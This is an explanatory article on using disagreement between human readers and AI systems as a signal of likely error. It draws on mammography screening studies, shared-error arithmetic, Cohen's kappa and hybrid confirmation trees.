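# Human–AI disagreement as a sign of hard cases and likely error

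## Independent judgments, disagreement and escalation

Human–AI disagreement occurs when a person and an AI system judge the same case and reach different answers. If the case has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement reveals an error before anyone knows who made it. Hospitals and other organisations that use AI can therefore treat disagreement as a reason for escalation, which means sending the case for another review or test before deciding it. Much of the evidence comes from breast cancer screening, because screening programmes follow large numbers of women for years and because comparing two readers' judgments predates today's AI systems.

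Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram, a set of low-dose X-ray images of the breasts, and must decide whether to recall the woman for further examination. An AI system analyses the same images. Their judgments are independent if the radiologist and the AI each make and record their own without seeing the other's. The case is disputed ("discordant" in medical papers) if only one of them flags the mammogram, and agreed ("concordant") if both flag it or neither does. Who has erred depends on whether the woman has cancer.

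| Radiologist | AI | Status | If she has cancer | If she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | Agreed | Both right | Both wrong |
| Flags | Does not flag | Disputed | AI misses a cancer | Radiologist raises a false alarm |
| Does not flag | Flags | Disputed | Radiologist misses a cancer | AI raises a false alarm |
| Does not flag | Does not flag | Agreed | Both wrong | Both right |

When the human and the AI disagree about whether a patient has cancer, exactly one of them is wrong, and the error is either a false positive (a false alarm) or a false negative (a missed cancer). If they agree, either both are right or both have made the same error, and comparing their answers cannot show which.

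### Establishing who was right

The reference standard is the evidence researchers accept as showing whether a woman had cancer. For a woman with a suspicious finding, this is usually a biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a sample of the tissue. Doctors do not take biopsies from women who were not recalled, so researchers wait to see which of them develop cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, for example, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) accepted laboratory results as proof of cancer and two years of normal follow-up as proof of its absence.

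The number of cancers a study counts depends a good deal on how long it follows the women after screening. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, examined English records for 401,682 women whose mammograms two people had read without seeing each other's decisions. Screening found cancer in 3,539 of them. Another 813 had an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed between routine screens, and the next screen found 2,504 more. Including these later cancers almost doubles the total. Neither count is clearly right, because some of the later cancers were absent or invisible at the first screen, but others may have been missed. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch screening, cites estimates that 17% to 58% of interval cancers are visible in hindsight on the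 earlier mammogram.

Quinn and colleagues used the widest count, and their figures for the first reader illustrate the usual measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, which was 3,513 of 6,856, or 51%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not flag, which was 95.7%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who have cancer, which was 3,513 of 20,563, or 17%. It was low despite the high specificity because women without cancer outnumbered women with it by more than 57 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms produced many of them. The sensitivity looks poor partly because of the long follow-up. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, counted interval cancers but not those found at the next screen, and put the sensitivity of the whole English process,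 with two readers, at about 82%.

An AI usually reaches a yes-or-no judgment by comparing a score with a threshold. The commercial system that Gommers tested scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and marks it on the image if the score is 43 or above. Quinn and colleagues point out that users can typically choose the threshold for recall. Changing that threshold changes which cases are disputed, even when the images are the same.

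A confidence score is a number that gives the probability that an answer is right, or from which that probability can be calculated. For instance, an estimated 2% chance of cancer means 98% confidence in the answer "no cancer". Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A well-calibrated system is right on about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence. A score of 90 on a manufacturer's scale cannot be assumed to mean a 90% chance of being right until someone has compared the scores with outcomes.

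### Double reading by two people

Screening programmes were escalating disputed cases well before AI could provide one of the readings. In double reading, two trained readers examine each mammogram. Many programmes add arbitration, in which one or more further reviewers settle their disagreements. Cooper and colleagues cite studies from 1994 onwards on the benefits of double reading. Dinnes, Moss and colleagues noted in an older systematic review that about half of the countries with mammography screening had adopted double reading.

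Two experts agree on most mammograms, because most are easy. In the English data of Quinn and colleagues, both readers flagged 12,667 women, only the first reader flagged 7,896, only the second flagged 6,366, and neither flagged 374,753. The readers agreed on 96% of the women. But they disagreed about 53% of the 26,929 women whom at least one of them flagged, so a high overall rate of agreement can hide frequent disagreement about the women who might be ill.

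Arbitration takes several forms. In the Dutch programme, according to Gommers, one of the two original readers looks again and may bring in a third reader. Norway holds a consensus meeting whenever at least one reader recommends recall, even if both agree on it. At a Dublin centre, three to five radiologists met regularly to review disputed cases, which made up 1.3% of 187,333 screenings. They referred 40% of these women for assessment and returned the rest to routine screening, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*

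*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) used a year of records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres to measure what the second reader and arbitration add. The first reader recalled 4.76% of the women. Recalling everyone flagged by either reader would have raised the rate to 6.19%. Arbitration brought it down to 4.08%, below the first reader's rate, because the arbitrators could dismiss the first reader's flags as well as the second's. They spared about 17,000 women a recall, a third of those either reader had flagged.

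The second reader alone flagged 627 of the 7,055 cancers that the programme detected (8.9%), or one additional cancer for roughly every 1,280 second readings. Of the 11,562 women whom only the second reader flagged, about one in 18 had a cancer that the programme detected, compared with about one in six of the women whom the first reader flagged. These counts leave out any cancer that the arbitrators wrongly dismissed.

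It is harder to say how much the 627 detections benefited the women. The invasive tumours among them were smaller on average (14.2 mm against 16.7 mm) and likely to be of lower grade, meaning less aggressive under the microscope. A larger share were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Early treatment may have helped some of the women, but others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning diagnosed with something that would never have harmed them. The team wanted follow-up data before judging the balance. The comparison with a single reader is also partly hypothetical. Yee reported in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that the readers knew whether they were reading first or second, and the team cautioned that someone working alone might read differently.

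Without arbitration, a second reader increases recalls, and someone still has to separate the additional cancers from the false alarms. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch screens and counted a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her. Adding the second reader raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%, detected cancers from 616 to 698, and false positives from 2,312 to 2,842.

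### Why the human must answer first

At 21 of the 33 English centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which makes agreement between the two harder to interpret. If the second reader copied every decision, no case would go to arbitration and all the first reader's mistakes would stand. Their agreement would not be evidence that the mammograms had been read correctly. Copying only some decisions would do similar damage on a smaller scale, and a supervisor might find it harder to notice.

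Cooper and colleagues examined whether second readers copied first readers' decisions in the records of 1,119,191 women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded to that decision and in 33.0% if not. When the first reader had not recalled her, blinding made almost no difference. Second readers therefore seemed to copy recalls, and a copied recall bypasses arbitration. After arbitration, the women whose second reader was blinded had a slightly lower recall rate (3.96% against 4.16%) and a higher positive predictive value (22.1% against 20.6%), with no clear difference in cancers detected. Some of this may reflect differences between centres. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, and copying cannot explain that because first readers made their decisions before the second readers did.

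The pull can be much stronger with an AI. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI's prompts in view. On the 14 mammograms showing cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the prompts. A reader who detects a cancer the AI missed creates a disagreement, which gives the error a chance of being corrected. With the prompts in view, more of the AI's misses would have passed as agreement that there was no cancer.

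The experiment was a small pilot, and the unaided round always came first, although practice would normally raise sensitivity. Readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, which simple copying does not explain. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal image on which six of ten readers raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did with the AI's prompts. Those prompts carried low scores, which may have reassured the readers. The AI's influence was useful there, but answers given under it are still not independent.

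Experience does not remove automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) warns against applying these figures directly to clinical practice, since the AI was simulated and gave a wrong suggestion on 12 of the 40 test images.

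Hiding part of the AI's output is not enough either. Gommers had nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms under three conditions: without AI, with all the AI's findings shown, and with its marks hidden until they pressed a button. When the AI's scores were misleading, the radiologists were worse at telling cancers from normal images with AI than without it, and hiding the marks made no significant difference. But both AI conditions showed an overall category of suspicion as soon as the image opened, so neither let the radiologists give their own answer first.

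Influence can also create disagreement. Sossavi and colleagues showed second readers the marks of a first reader, sometimes a person and sometimes an AI. When the first readings were equally mistaken, second readers had about twice the odds of overturning one if it came from the AI. They also corrected more of the first reader's errors when they knew whether a person or an AI had made the marks (19.1% against 13.6%). More scrutiny is welcome, but it means that the rate of disagreement depended on how the first reader was labelled as well as on the image.

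The practical remedy is to record the human's answer before revealing the AI's, and to compare the AI's answer with that first answer rather than a later revision. In the pathology experiment of *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, and their final answers still moved about halfway towards the AI's, whether this made them more or less accurate. Recording the human's answer first still doesn't make human and AI errors unrelated. A radiologist and an AI that have never seen each other's answers can both miss a faint tumour in dense tissue, and the more often that happens, the less useful disagreement is as a warning.

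### Three views of what to do

People who accept the case for independent answers can still differ over what to do when those answers conflict. One view is that every disputed case should go to a senior reviewer or for further tests, since at least one of the answers must be wrong and looking again usually does less harm than missing a cancer. Another is that cases should get more human attention when the AI is unsure, whether or not the first human reader agrees with it. Gommers favours a workflow of this kind, in which radiologists would not read mammograms that the AI confidently judges normal. Its success depends on the quality of the AI's confidence scores. Sceptics of escalation reply that most disagreements are harmless because they concern borderline findings or false alarms, and that reviewing them all would take up expert time that other patients need.

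## Why disagreement marks error: the arithmetic

Whether disputed cases deserve a senior reviewer depends on how many errors they contain, who made them, and how many the agreed cases contain. To calculate these, let *h* be the human's error rate, *a* the AI's error rate, and *c* the share of all cases that both get wrong. When a question has only two possible answers, such as "recall" or "do not recall", every case falls into one of four cells.

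| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 1 − *h* − *a* + *c* (agreed) | *a* − *c* (disputed) |
| **Human wrong** | *h* − *c* (disputed) | *c* (agreed) |

Adding the two disputed cells gives the disputed share of cases:

disputed share = *h* + *a* − 2*c*

The formula subtracts *c* twice because a shared error counts once in *h* and once in *a* but causes no disagreement. If the errors are independent, meaning that a human mistake on a case makes an AI mistake neither more nor less likely, *c* is *h* × *a*. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses this special case to predict how often a person and an AI will disagree, and so how often someone else must break the tie.

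Two more formulas follow from the table:

capture share for human errors = 1 − *c*/*h*

error rate in agreed cases = *c* / (1 − disputed share)

The capture share is the most that a review of disputed cases could correct. The review will correct less if reviewers sometimes side with the wrong party.

### Every disputed case contains an error

When a human and an AI disagree on a yes/no case, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates in disputed cases must add up to 100%, however skilled they are. A hospital might find that its doctors were wrong in half of the cases they disputed with an AI, compared with a tenth of cases overall. Some of that difference follows from the arithmetic alone, so it is weaker evidence of the AI's value than it seems.

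Suppose a doctor errs on 10% of cases and the hospital replaces the AI with a coin toss. The coin will contradict about half of the doctor's answers, and every disputed case will contain an error, either the doctor's or the coin's. But the doctor will be wrong in only 10% of the disputed cases, the same rate as in the agreed ones. Reviewing the disputed half would therefore catch about half of the doctor's errors, as would reviewing a random half of all cases.

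To judge whether disagreement is a useful signal, the hospital therefore needs to know the size of the disputed set, the capture share, who tends to be right in disputed cases, and the error rate in agreed cases. The next table gives these figures for a human and an AI that are each wrong in 10% of cases.

| Share of cases both get wrong | Disputed share | Human error rate in disputed cases | Error rate in agreed cases | Capture share |
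|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 18% | 50% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 10% (all errors shared) | 0% | None to measure | 10% | 0% |

From the first row to the second, the capture share falls from 90% to 50%, but the error rate in disputed cases stays at half because two equally accurate parties always split their disputes evenly. The disputed share falls from 18% to 10% only because more of the errors are in the agreed cases. A manager might mistake this fall for progress, since it would also reduce the reviewers' workload.

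### How far errors can overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of language models that judged the same claims. Their formula for shared error adds a second term to the product of the error rates:

*c* = *h* × *a* + *ρ* × √[*h*(1 − *h*) × *a*(1 − *a*)]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two parties' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if the parties tend to fail on the same cases. When both error rates are 10%, a correlation of 0.44 raises the share of cases that both get wrong from 1% to 5%.

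Two parties' error rates don't determine how many errors they share. The shared errors cannot outnumber the more accurate party's errors, but when both error rates are low, they can be any number from zero up to that limit. For error rates of 10% and 5%, Gorbett and colleagues calculate a shared-error rate of 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% at most. Measuring how well disagreements between a doctor and an AI mark errors therefore requires testing both on the same cases.

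If a hospital has measured both error rates, it can calculate the share of cases both get wrong from the share they dispute, since *c* = (*h* + *a* − disputed share)/2. Two parties with 10% error rates should dispute 18% of cases if their errors are independent. If they dispute only 10%, they are both wrong on 5%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies similar reasoning to groups of AI advisers, treating fewer splits than expected as evidence of linked errors once researchers have allowed for differences in accuracy and case difficulty.

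The party with the lower overall error rate is right in most disputed cases. The share of cases that only the human gets wrong exceeds the share that only the AI gets wrong by *h* − *a*, however much their errors overlap. More overlap means fewer disputes, so the more accurate party is right in a larger share of them. If the human errs on 10% of cases and the AI on 5%, the AI is right in 68% of disputed cases when their errors are independent. If the human shares every one of the AI's errors, the AI is right in all disputed cases, and reviewing them would reach half of the human's errors and none of the AI's.

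### Hard cases

Human and AI errors can overlap even if neither influences the other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases are easy and 200 are hard. The human and the AI each err on 2.5% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones, so each has an overall error rate of 10%. Within each group, their errors are independent.

The two parties will dispute 39 of the easy cases and 96 of the hard ones. Hard cases are only a fifth of all cases but 71% of the disputed ones, so disagreement is a good sign that a case is difficult. But the parties will also agree on 104 hard cases and both be wrong on about 32 of them, nearly a third, while they will both be wrong on almost no easy cases. The shared-error rate is therefore 3.25% rather than the 1% that the overall error rates would suggest, and the capture share falls from 90% to 67.5%. Agreement is reassuring on average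 mainly because most cases are easy.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 language models contradicted the human reference answer on 38 items of one language test, whereas independent errors would predict far fewer than one such item. As the paper notes, differences in difficulty can produce such clusters, so the overlap alone does not show that the models share a particular flaw. A wrong or debatable reference answer could also make all the models appear wrong on the same item. Errors can also overlap heavily between just two systems. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents were both wrong on 13.4% of cases, against 3.8% expected from independent errors.

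### More than two answers

If a doctor must choose among several diagnoses, the doctor and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. The formulas then include *d*, the share of cases on which they give different wrong answers, and *c* covers only the cases on which they give the same wrong answer. The disputed share becomes *h* + *a* − 2*c* − *d*. The capture share is still 1 − *c*/*h*, but the doctor's and the AI's error rates in disputed cases add up to more than 100%.

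Disagreement can catch a larger share of errors when there are more possible answers. Suppose each case has one right answer and four equally likely wrong ones, and each party errs on 10% of cases, independently of the other. Both will be wrong on 1% of cases, but they will give the same wrong answer on only 0.25%. The capture share rises to 97.5%, and the error rate in agreed cases falls to 0.3%. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) relies on this effect in a system for transcribing historical documents. Two AI models read the same field, and people examine the image if the outputs differ, so an error escapes review only if both models produce the same wrong text.

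Some wrong answers are usually more tempting than others, though. A smudged 7 may look like a 1 to both readers, and a doctor and an AI may both mistake one disease for a similar one. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) describes a way to measure this. It takes only the cases that a person and a machine both get wrong, and compares how often they choose the same wrong answer with how often they would by chance. When the two disagree, both may still be wrong, and a reviewer who can only choose between their answers will then fail.

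### A rare disease

In screening, the type of error matters as well as the number. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 80 of them have cancer. The human reader and the AI both have a sensitivity of 80%, but the human's specificity is 96% and the AI's is 94%. Their errors are independent among women with cancer and among women without it. The expected results, rounded to whole women, are as follows.

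| Who flags the mammogram | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Total | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 51 | 24 | 75 | 68% |
| Human only | 13 | 373 | 386 | 3.3% |
| AI only | 13 | 571 | 584 | 2.2% |
| Neither | 3 | 8,952 | 8,955 | 0.04% |

The human reader misses 16 cancers. Without the AI's answer, a woman the human has not flagged has about a 0.17% chance of having cancer. That chance rises to 2.2% if the AI flags her mammogram and falls to 0.04% if it does not. The AI therefore divides the women the human would have sent home into two groups, one with about sixty times the risk of the other. The smaller, higher-risk group contains 13 of the 16 missed cancers, a capture share of about 80%.

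Yet 98% of the women whom only the AI flags do not have cancer, so a reviewer would have to examine about 46 of them to find one missed cancer. Cancer is so rare that the risk remains small even after a sixtyfold increase. For the same reason, whichever party answers "no cancer" is usually right when the two disagree. The AI is right in 97% of the cases that only the human flags.

A single error rate for all disputed cases would hide the difference between false alarms and missed cancers. The human and the AI disagree on 970 mammograms, and the human is wrong about 386 of them, or 40%. Of those errors, 373 are false alarms and only 13 are missed cancers. A screening programme would need to look at different disputes to find cancers than to spare healthy women a recall.

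The sixtyfold difference also depends on the human and the AI making errors independently. If the AI missed 8 of the human's 16 missed cancers, rather than about 3, the chance of cancer would be 1.4% when only the AI flagged a mammogram and 0.09% when neither did. The risk would still be about fifteen times higher in the disputed group, but the capture share would fall to 50%.

### Cohen's kappa

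Studies often give the percentage of cases on which two parties agree, but this percentage can be high even if one of them contributes nothing. In the English screening records of Quinn and colleagues, the two readers agreed on 96% of women. The first reader flagged only about 5% of women, so a second reader who never flagged anyone would have agreed with the first on 95%.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two unrelated sets of answers would produce:

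kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each party gives each answer. If each says yes to 20% of cases, chance alone would make both say yes to 4% and both say no to 64%, so they would agree on 68%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an example in which observer A agrees with B on 80% of cases and with C on 80%. Kappa is 0.37 for A and B, but 0 for A and C, because C says no to everything. For the two English readers, kappa is about 0.62.

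Kappa has a serious weakness when one answer is rare. In the screening example above, the human and the AI agree on 90% of mammograms, but kappa is only 0.08, which counts as "poor" agreement on a widely used scale that the University of York reproduces. If half of the women had cancer and both parties kept the same sensitivity and specificity, kappa would be 0.58, or "moderate". Researchers often add cancer cases to a test set so that they have enough to study, and the kappa from such a set does not apply to ordinary screening.

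Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, met the same problem when three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04 because they put nearly all the trials in one category. The team recommends another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88 for the same answers. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* adds that kappa's correction for chance treats raters as if they were always guessing, which describes experts poorly. A low kappa between a doctor and an AI therefore doesn't prove that either is unreliable, or show how many errors a hospital would find by reviewing their disagreements.

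Kappa becomes more useful for this purpose if researchers apply it to whether each answer was right or wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calls the result error consistency and uses it to compare people with image-recognition systems. When both are highly accurate, they agree on most images because both are right, so their few errors are the best evidence of whether they work in similar ways. Researchers calculate expected agreement from the two error rates. If each party is wrong on 10% of cases and both are wrong on 5%, they agree on 90% of cases instead of the 82% expected if their errors were independent, which gives an error consistency of 0.44.

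*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to interpret that number. If two parties are equally accurate, an error consistency of 0.44 is what would result if one copied the other on 44% of cases and judged the rest independently. Hard cases can produce the same value without any copying. The interpretation is less simple when accuracies differ, because a large gap in accuracy keeps error consistency low, and if one party is perfect, error consistency is zero however often the other errs.

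Klein and colleagues also found that small studies measure error consistency poorly. In their simulations, even 400 trials left a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in some earlier work. Much of the difficulty is that shared errors are rare. If two parties with 10% error rates err independently, they will both be wrong in only about four cases out of 400, and one or two more or fewer will change the estimate noticeably.

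### Disagreement in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers were using disagreement to save human work decades ago, though usually to train a model rather than to catch its mistakes. Unlabelled examples are often plentiful, but having a person label them is expensive. In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by committee*, proposed training several models on the same data and asking for labels where the models disagreed most. In the two simple problems they analysed, the error fell exponentially with the number of labels.

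*Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) proved that the error falls this fast in a more general class of problems. It analysed the simplest committee, one with two members. The algorithm picks two rules at random from those that fit all the labels so far and applies both to a new example. It discards the example if their predictions match; otherwise it gets the label and eliminates every rule that gives the wrong answer. It stops after a long enough run of agreement.

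Agreement is good evidence of accuracy in this setting because Freund and colleagues treat the correct rule as a random draw from the same set as the two committee members. On average, the members therefore disagree with each other exactly as often as either disagrees with the correct rule. The analysis also assumes that the labels contain no mistakes. Agreement between a radiologist and an AI has no such guarantee, because both may have learned from the same incomplete records, and neither is a random draw from a set that includes the right answer.

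A related method, co-training, gives two rules different information about the same example. To decide whether a name refers to a person, an organisation or a place, one rule might use only the name and the other only the surrounding words. Blum and Mitchell introduced the method in 1998 and assumed that these two kinds of information are independent once the right answer is known. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, by Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, showed that under this assumption the rate of disagreement on unlabelled examples can put an upper limit on each rule's error rate. A few labels are still needed, because two rules that swapped all the categories in the same way would agree perfectly.

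The yes/no formulas show why such a limit is possible. If errors are independent, the disputed share equals *h* + *a*(1 − 2*h*), which is at least *h* when the human is right more than half the time. The same holds for the AI's error rate, *a*, when the AI is right more than half the time. So if two parties who both meet this condition make independent errors and dispute 5% of cases, each has an error rate of at most 5%. This guarantee fails when errors are shared, because two parties who make all the same mistakes never disagree, whatever their error rate. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice. It is especially doubtful when a doctor and an AI examine the same image.

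Without an assumption about independence, the disputed share sets only a lower limit on the average of the two error rates, which must be at least half that share. Platanios and colleagues tried to recover the error rates by comparing three classifiers. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the three pairwise agreement rates can be used to calculate the three unknown error rates. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) disputes their solution, partly because it can produce irrational numbers, which cannot equal a count of errors divided by a count of cases.

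Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave two language models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and asked about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both, they share an error. In their illustration, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true claim. The test detects those 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept only the false claim, which nobody could distinguish from agreement on the truth without knowing the right answers.

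## The case for escalating every disagreement

When a person and an AI disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and supporters of escalating every dispute think that is reason enough to ask someone else to judge the case. The best-developed version of their view is the hybrid confirmation tree, a decision rule that Julian Berger, Pantelis Analytis, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues have tested on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to forecasting. A person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer is final if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

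The rule applies however confident the AI is, so even a confident mistake triggers a review, as long as the first person gets the case right.

### Accuracy and human work

Let *p* be the probability that a person is right and *q* the probability that the AI is right. Assume for now that both people are equally accurate and that all errors are independent. The tree then produces the right answer in the following cases.

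| First person | AI | Tiebreaker | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | *pq* |
| Right | Wrong | Right | *p*(1 − *q*)*p* |
| Wrong | Right | Right | (1 − *p*)*qp* |

Adding the rows gives the tree's accuracy:

accuracy = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*

One person judges every case and a second judges only the disputed ones, so the expected number of people consulted is 1 plus the disputed share:

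people per case = 2 − [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

Suppose the AI and each person are right 90% of the time, and a second person decides whenever the AI and the first person disagree. The accuracy is 81% + 8.1% + 8.1% = 97.2%, using an average of 1.18 people per case. A majority vote of three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree, is equally accurate but uses 2.18 people, so the AI replaces one person without reducing accuracy.

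The tree still gets 2.8% of cases wrong. Shared errors account for 1 percentage point of this and the tiebreaker's mistakes for the other 1.8, so a better tiebreaker could prevent most of the remaining errors.

Under the same assumptions, the tree is more accurate than one person whenever the AI is right more than half the time, and more accurate than the three-person vote whenever the AI is more accurate than a person.

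### Results from six datasets

In February 2026 the team published a test of the tree on six existing sets of judgments. For each case, they took pairs of people who had judged it, placed the AI's answer between theirs and worked out what the tree would have decided. They compared the result with a three-person majority vote.

| Task | People | Cases | Tree's gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
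|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing melanoma from magnified skin images | 157 dermatologists | 100 | 10.4 |
| Diagnosing melanoma from ordinary photographs | 145 dermatologists | 100 | 8.5 |
| Detecting deepfake videos | 132 | 54 | 7.9 |
| Predicting whether defendants would be rearrested | 400 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| Forecasting world events (Hybrid Forecasting Competition) | 111 | 52 | 10.4 |
| Forecasting world events (ForecastBench) | 500 | 422 | 4.5 |

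The tree also used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than the vote. It was more accurate than even a majority vote of 15 people in all six datasets. This is not so surprising, because adding voters doesn't correct a mistake that most people make.

The team set each AI's threshold at the level that made the tree most accurate, which could have exaggerated the tree's accuracy. To check, they repeatedly chose a threshold using four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest. The tree's advantage over the vote stayed about the same.

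### Why the AI alone did better

The AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than the people. If accuracy were all that mattered, these organisations should have let the AI decide every case.

The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people contradict it. It therefore improves on the AI only if two people who agree are right more often than the AI. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right in 98.8% of the cases on which they agree, so the tree improves on any AI less accurate than that. If each is right only 70% of the time, the figure falls to 84.5%.

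However, people tend to make the same mistakes on hard cases, and a tiebreaker who repeats the first person's mistake overrules an AI that was right. The team modelled this by assuming that the second person copies the first on some share of cases and judges the rest independently.

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. The next table applies the team's formulas under two assumptions. Under the first, people's errors are independent. Under the second, their answers match as if everyone after the first person copied that person's answer on 30% of cases.

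| Method | People's errors independent | People's errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 80% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 78.8% |
| Three-person majority vote | 78.4% | 74.1% |

A moderate overlap in people's mistakes is enough to make the tree less accurate than the AI alone. The tree is still more accurate than the three-person vote, because it replaces one of three people who tend to make the same mistakes with an AI that makes different ones.

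The data fit this explanation. In five of the six datasets, people agreed with one another more than they agreed with the AI, after correcting for chance. The median difference in Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.09 for deepfakes to 0.70 for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the sixth dataset, rearrest, people agreed slightly more with the AI than with one another. When the team put the measured correlations into their model, it predicted that the tree would outperform the vote but not the AI in every dataset.

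As AI becomes more accurate, the tree is harder to justify on accuracy alone, because two people who contradict the AI are less likely to be right. The newest system in the February comparison was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from June 2024, and current models are much more capable.

But people can still add something to an AI that is more accurate than they are. *In search for complementarity* (Berger, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of deepfakes, rearrest and skin tumours, found that a tree of high-performing people could be more accurate than the algorithm alone, because skilled people tended to disagree with it on the right cases. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining medical experts with AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI. Other ways of combining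 answers may use human knowledge better than a tiebreak does. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* reports success with a method that weights each answer by confidence.

### Separate answers or AI advice

Many organisations use AI as an adviser, showing its answer to a person who accepts or rejects it. In spring 2026 Berger's team compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets containing 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, identifying false headlines and detecting fake hotel reviews.

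Across all the data, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice. The estimated gain was positive in all ten datasets, but it ranged from 0.3 points for judging whether beer reviews were favourable to 6.7 points for hotel reviews. In four datasets, the uncertainty range included zero. The simple average across datasets is about 3.4 points. The pooled figure is probably higher than this average because the rearrest task, where the gain was 5.8 points, made up 1,983 of the 3,220 cases.

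The team's formula for a person with AI advice helps to explain the tree's advantage. Let *r* be the share of correct advice that people follow when it contradicts their own answer, and *f* the share of wrong advice that they follow. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, then:

accuracy with advice = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*qr*

The tree's formula is the same except that the tiebreaker's accuracy, *p*, replaces both *r* and 1 − *f*. The better method therefore depends on whether people are better at judging the AI's advice than a second person is at judging the case. If people and the AI are all right 90% of the time, someone taking advice could match the tree by following 90% of the AI's correct advice and rejecting 90% of its wrong advice. That is difficult because the person has already reached the opposite answer and often has little evidence about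 which of them is wrong.

The researchers separated people's ability to distinguish good advice from bad from their general willingness to follow advice. They measured the ability with *d*′, a statistic from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who follows correct and wrong advice equally often has a *d*′ of 0, while the 90% example requires a *d*′ of about 2.6. Using these measures, the team's model correctly predicted in 37 of 41 comparisons whether the tree or AI advice would be more accurate. In the other four, the difference was too small to matter or uncertain.

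People in these datasets usually kept their original answers when the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate on average. People can also defer too much. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent on a realistic statistical analysis. 86% of the time, the analysts chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour. Often more than one choice was reasonable, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. The tree avoids both problems because no one using it has to evaluate the AI's advice.

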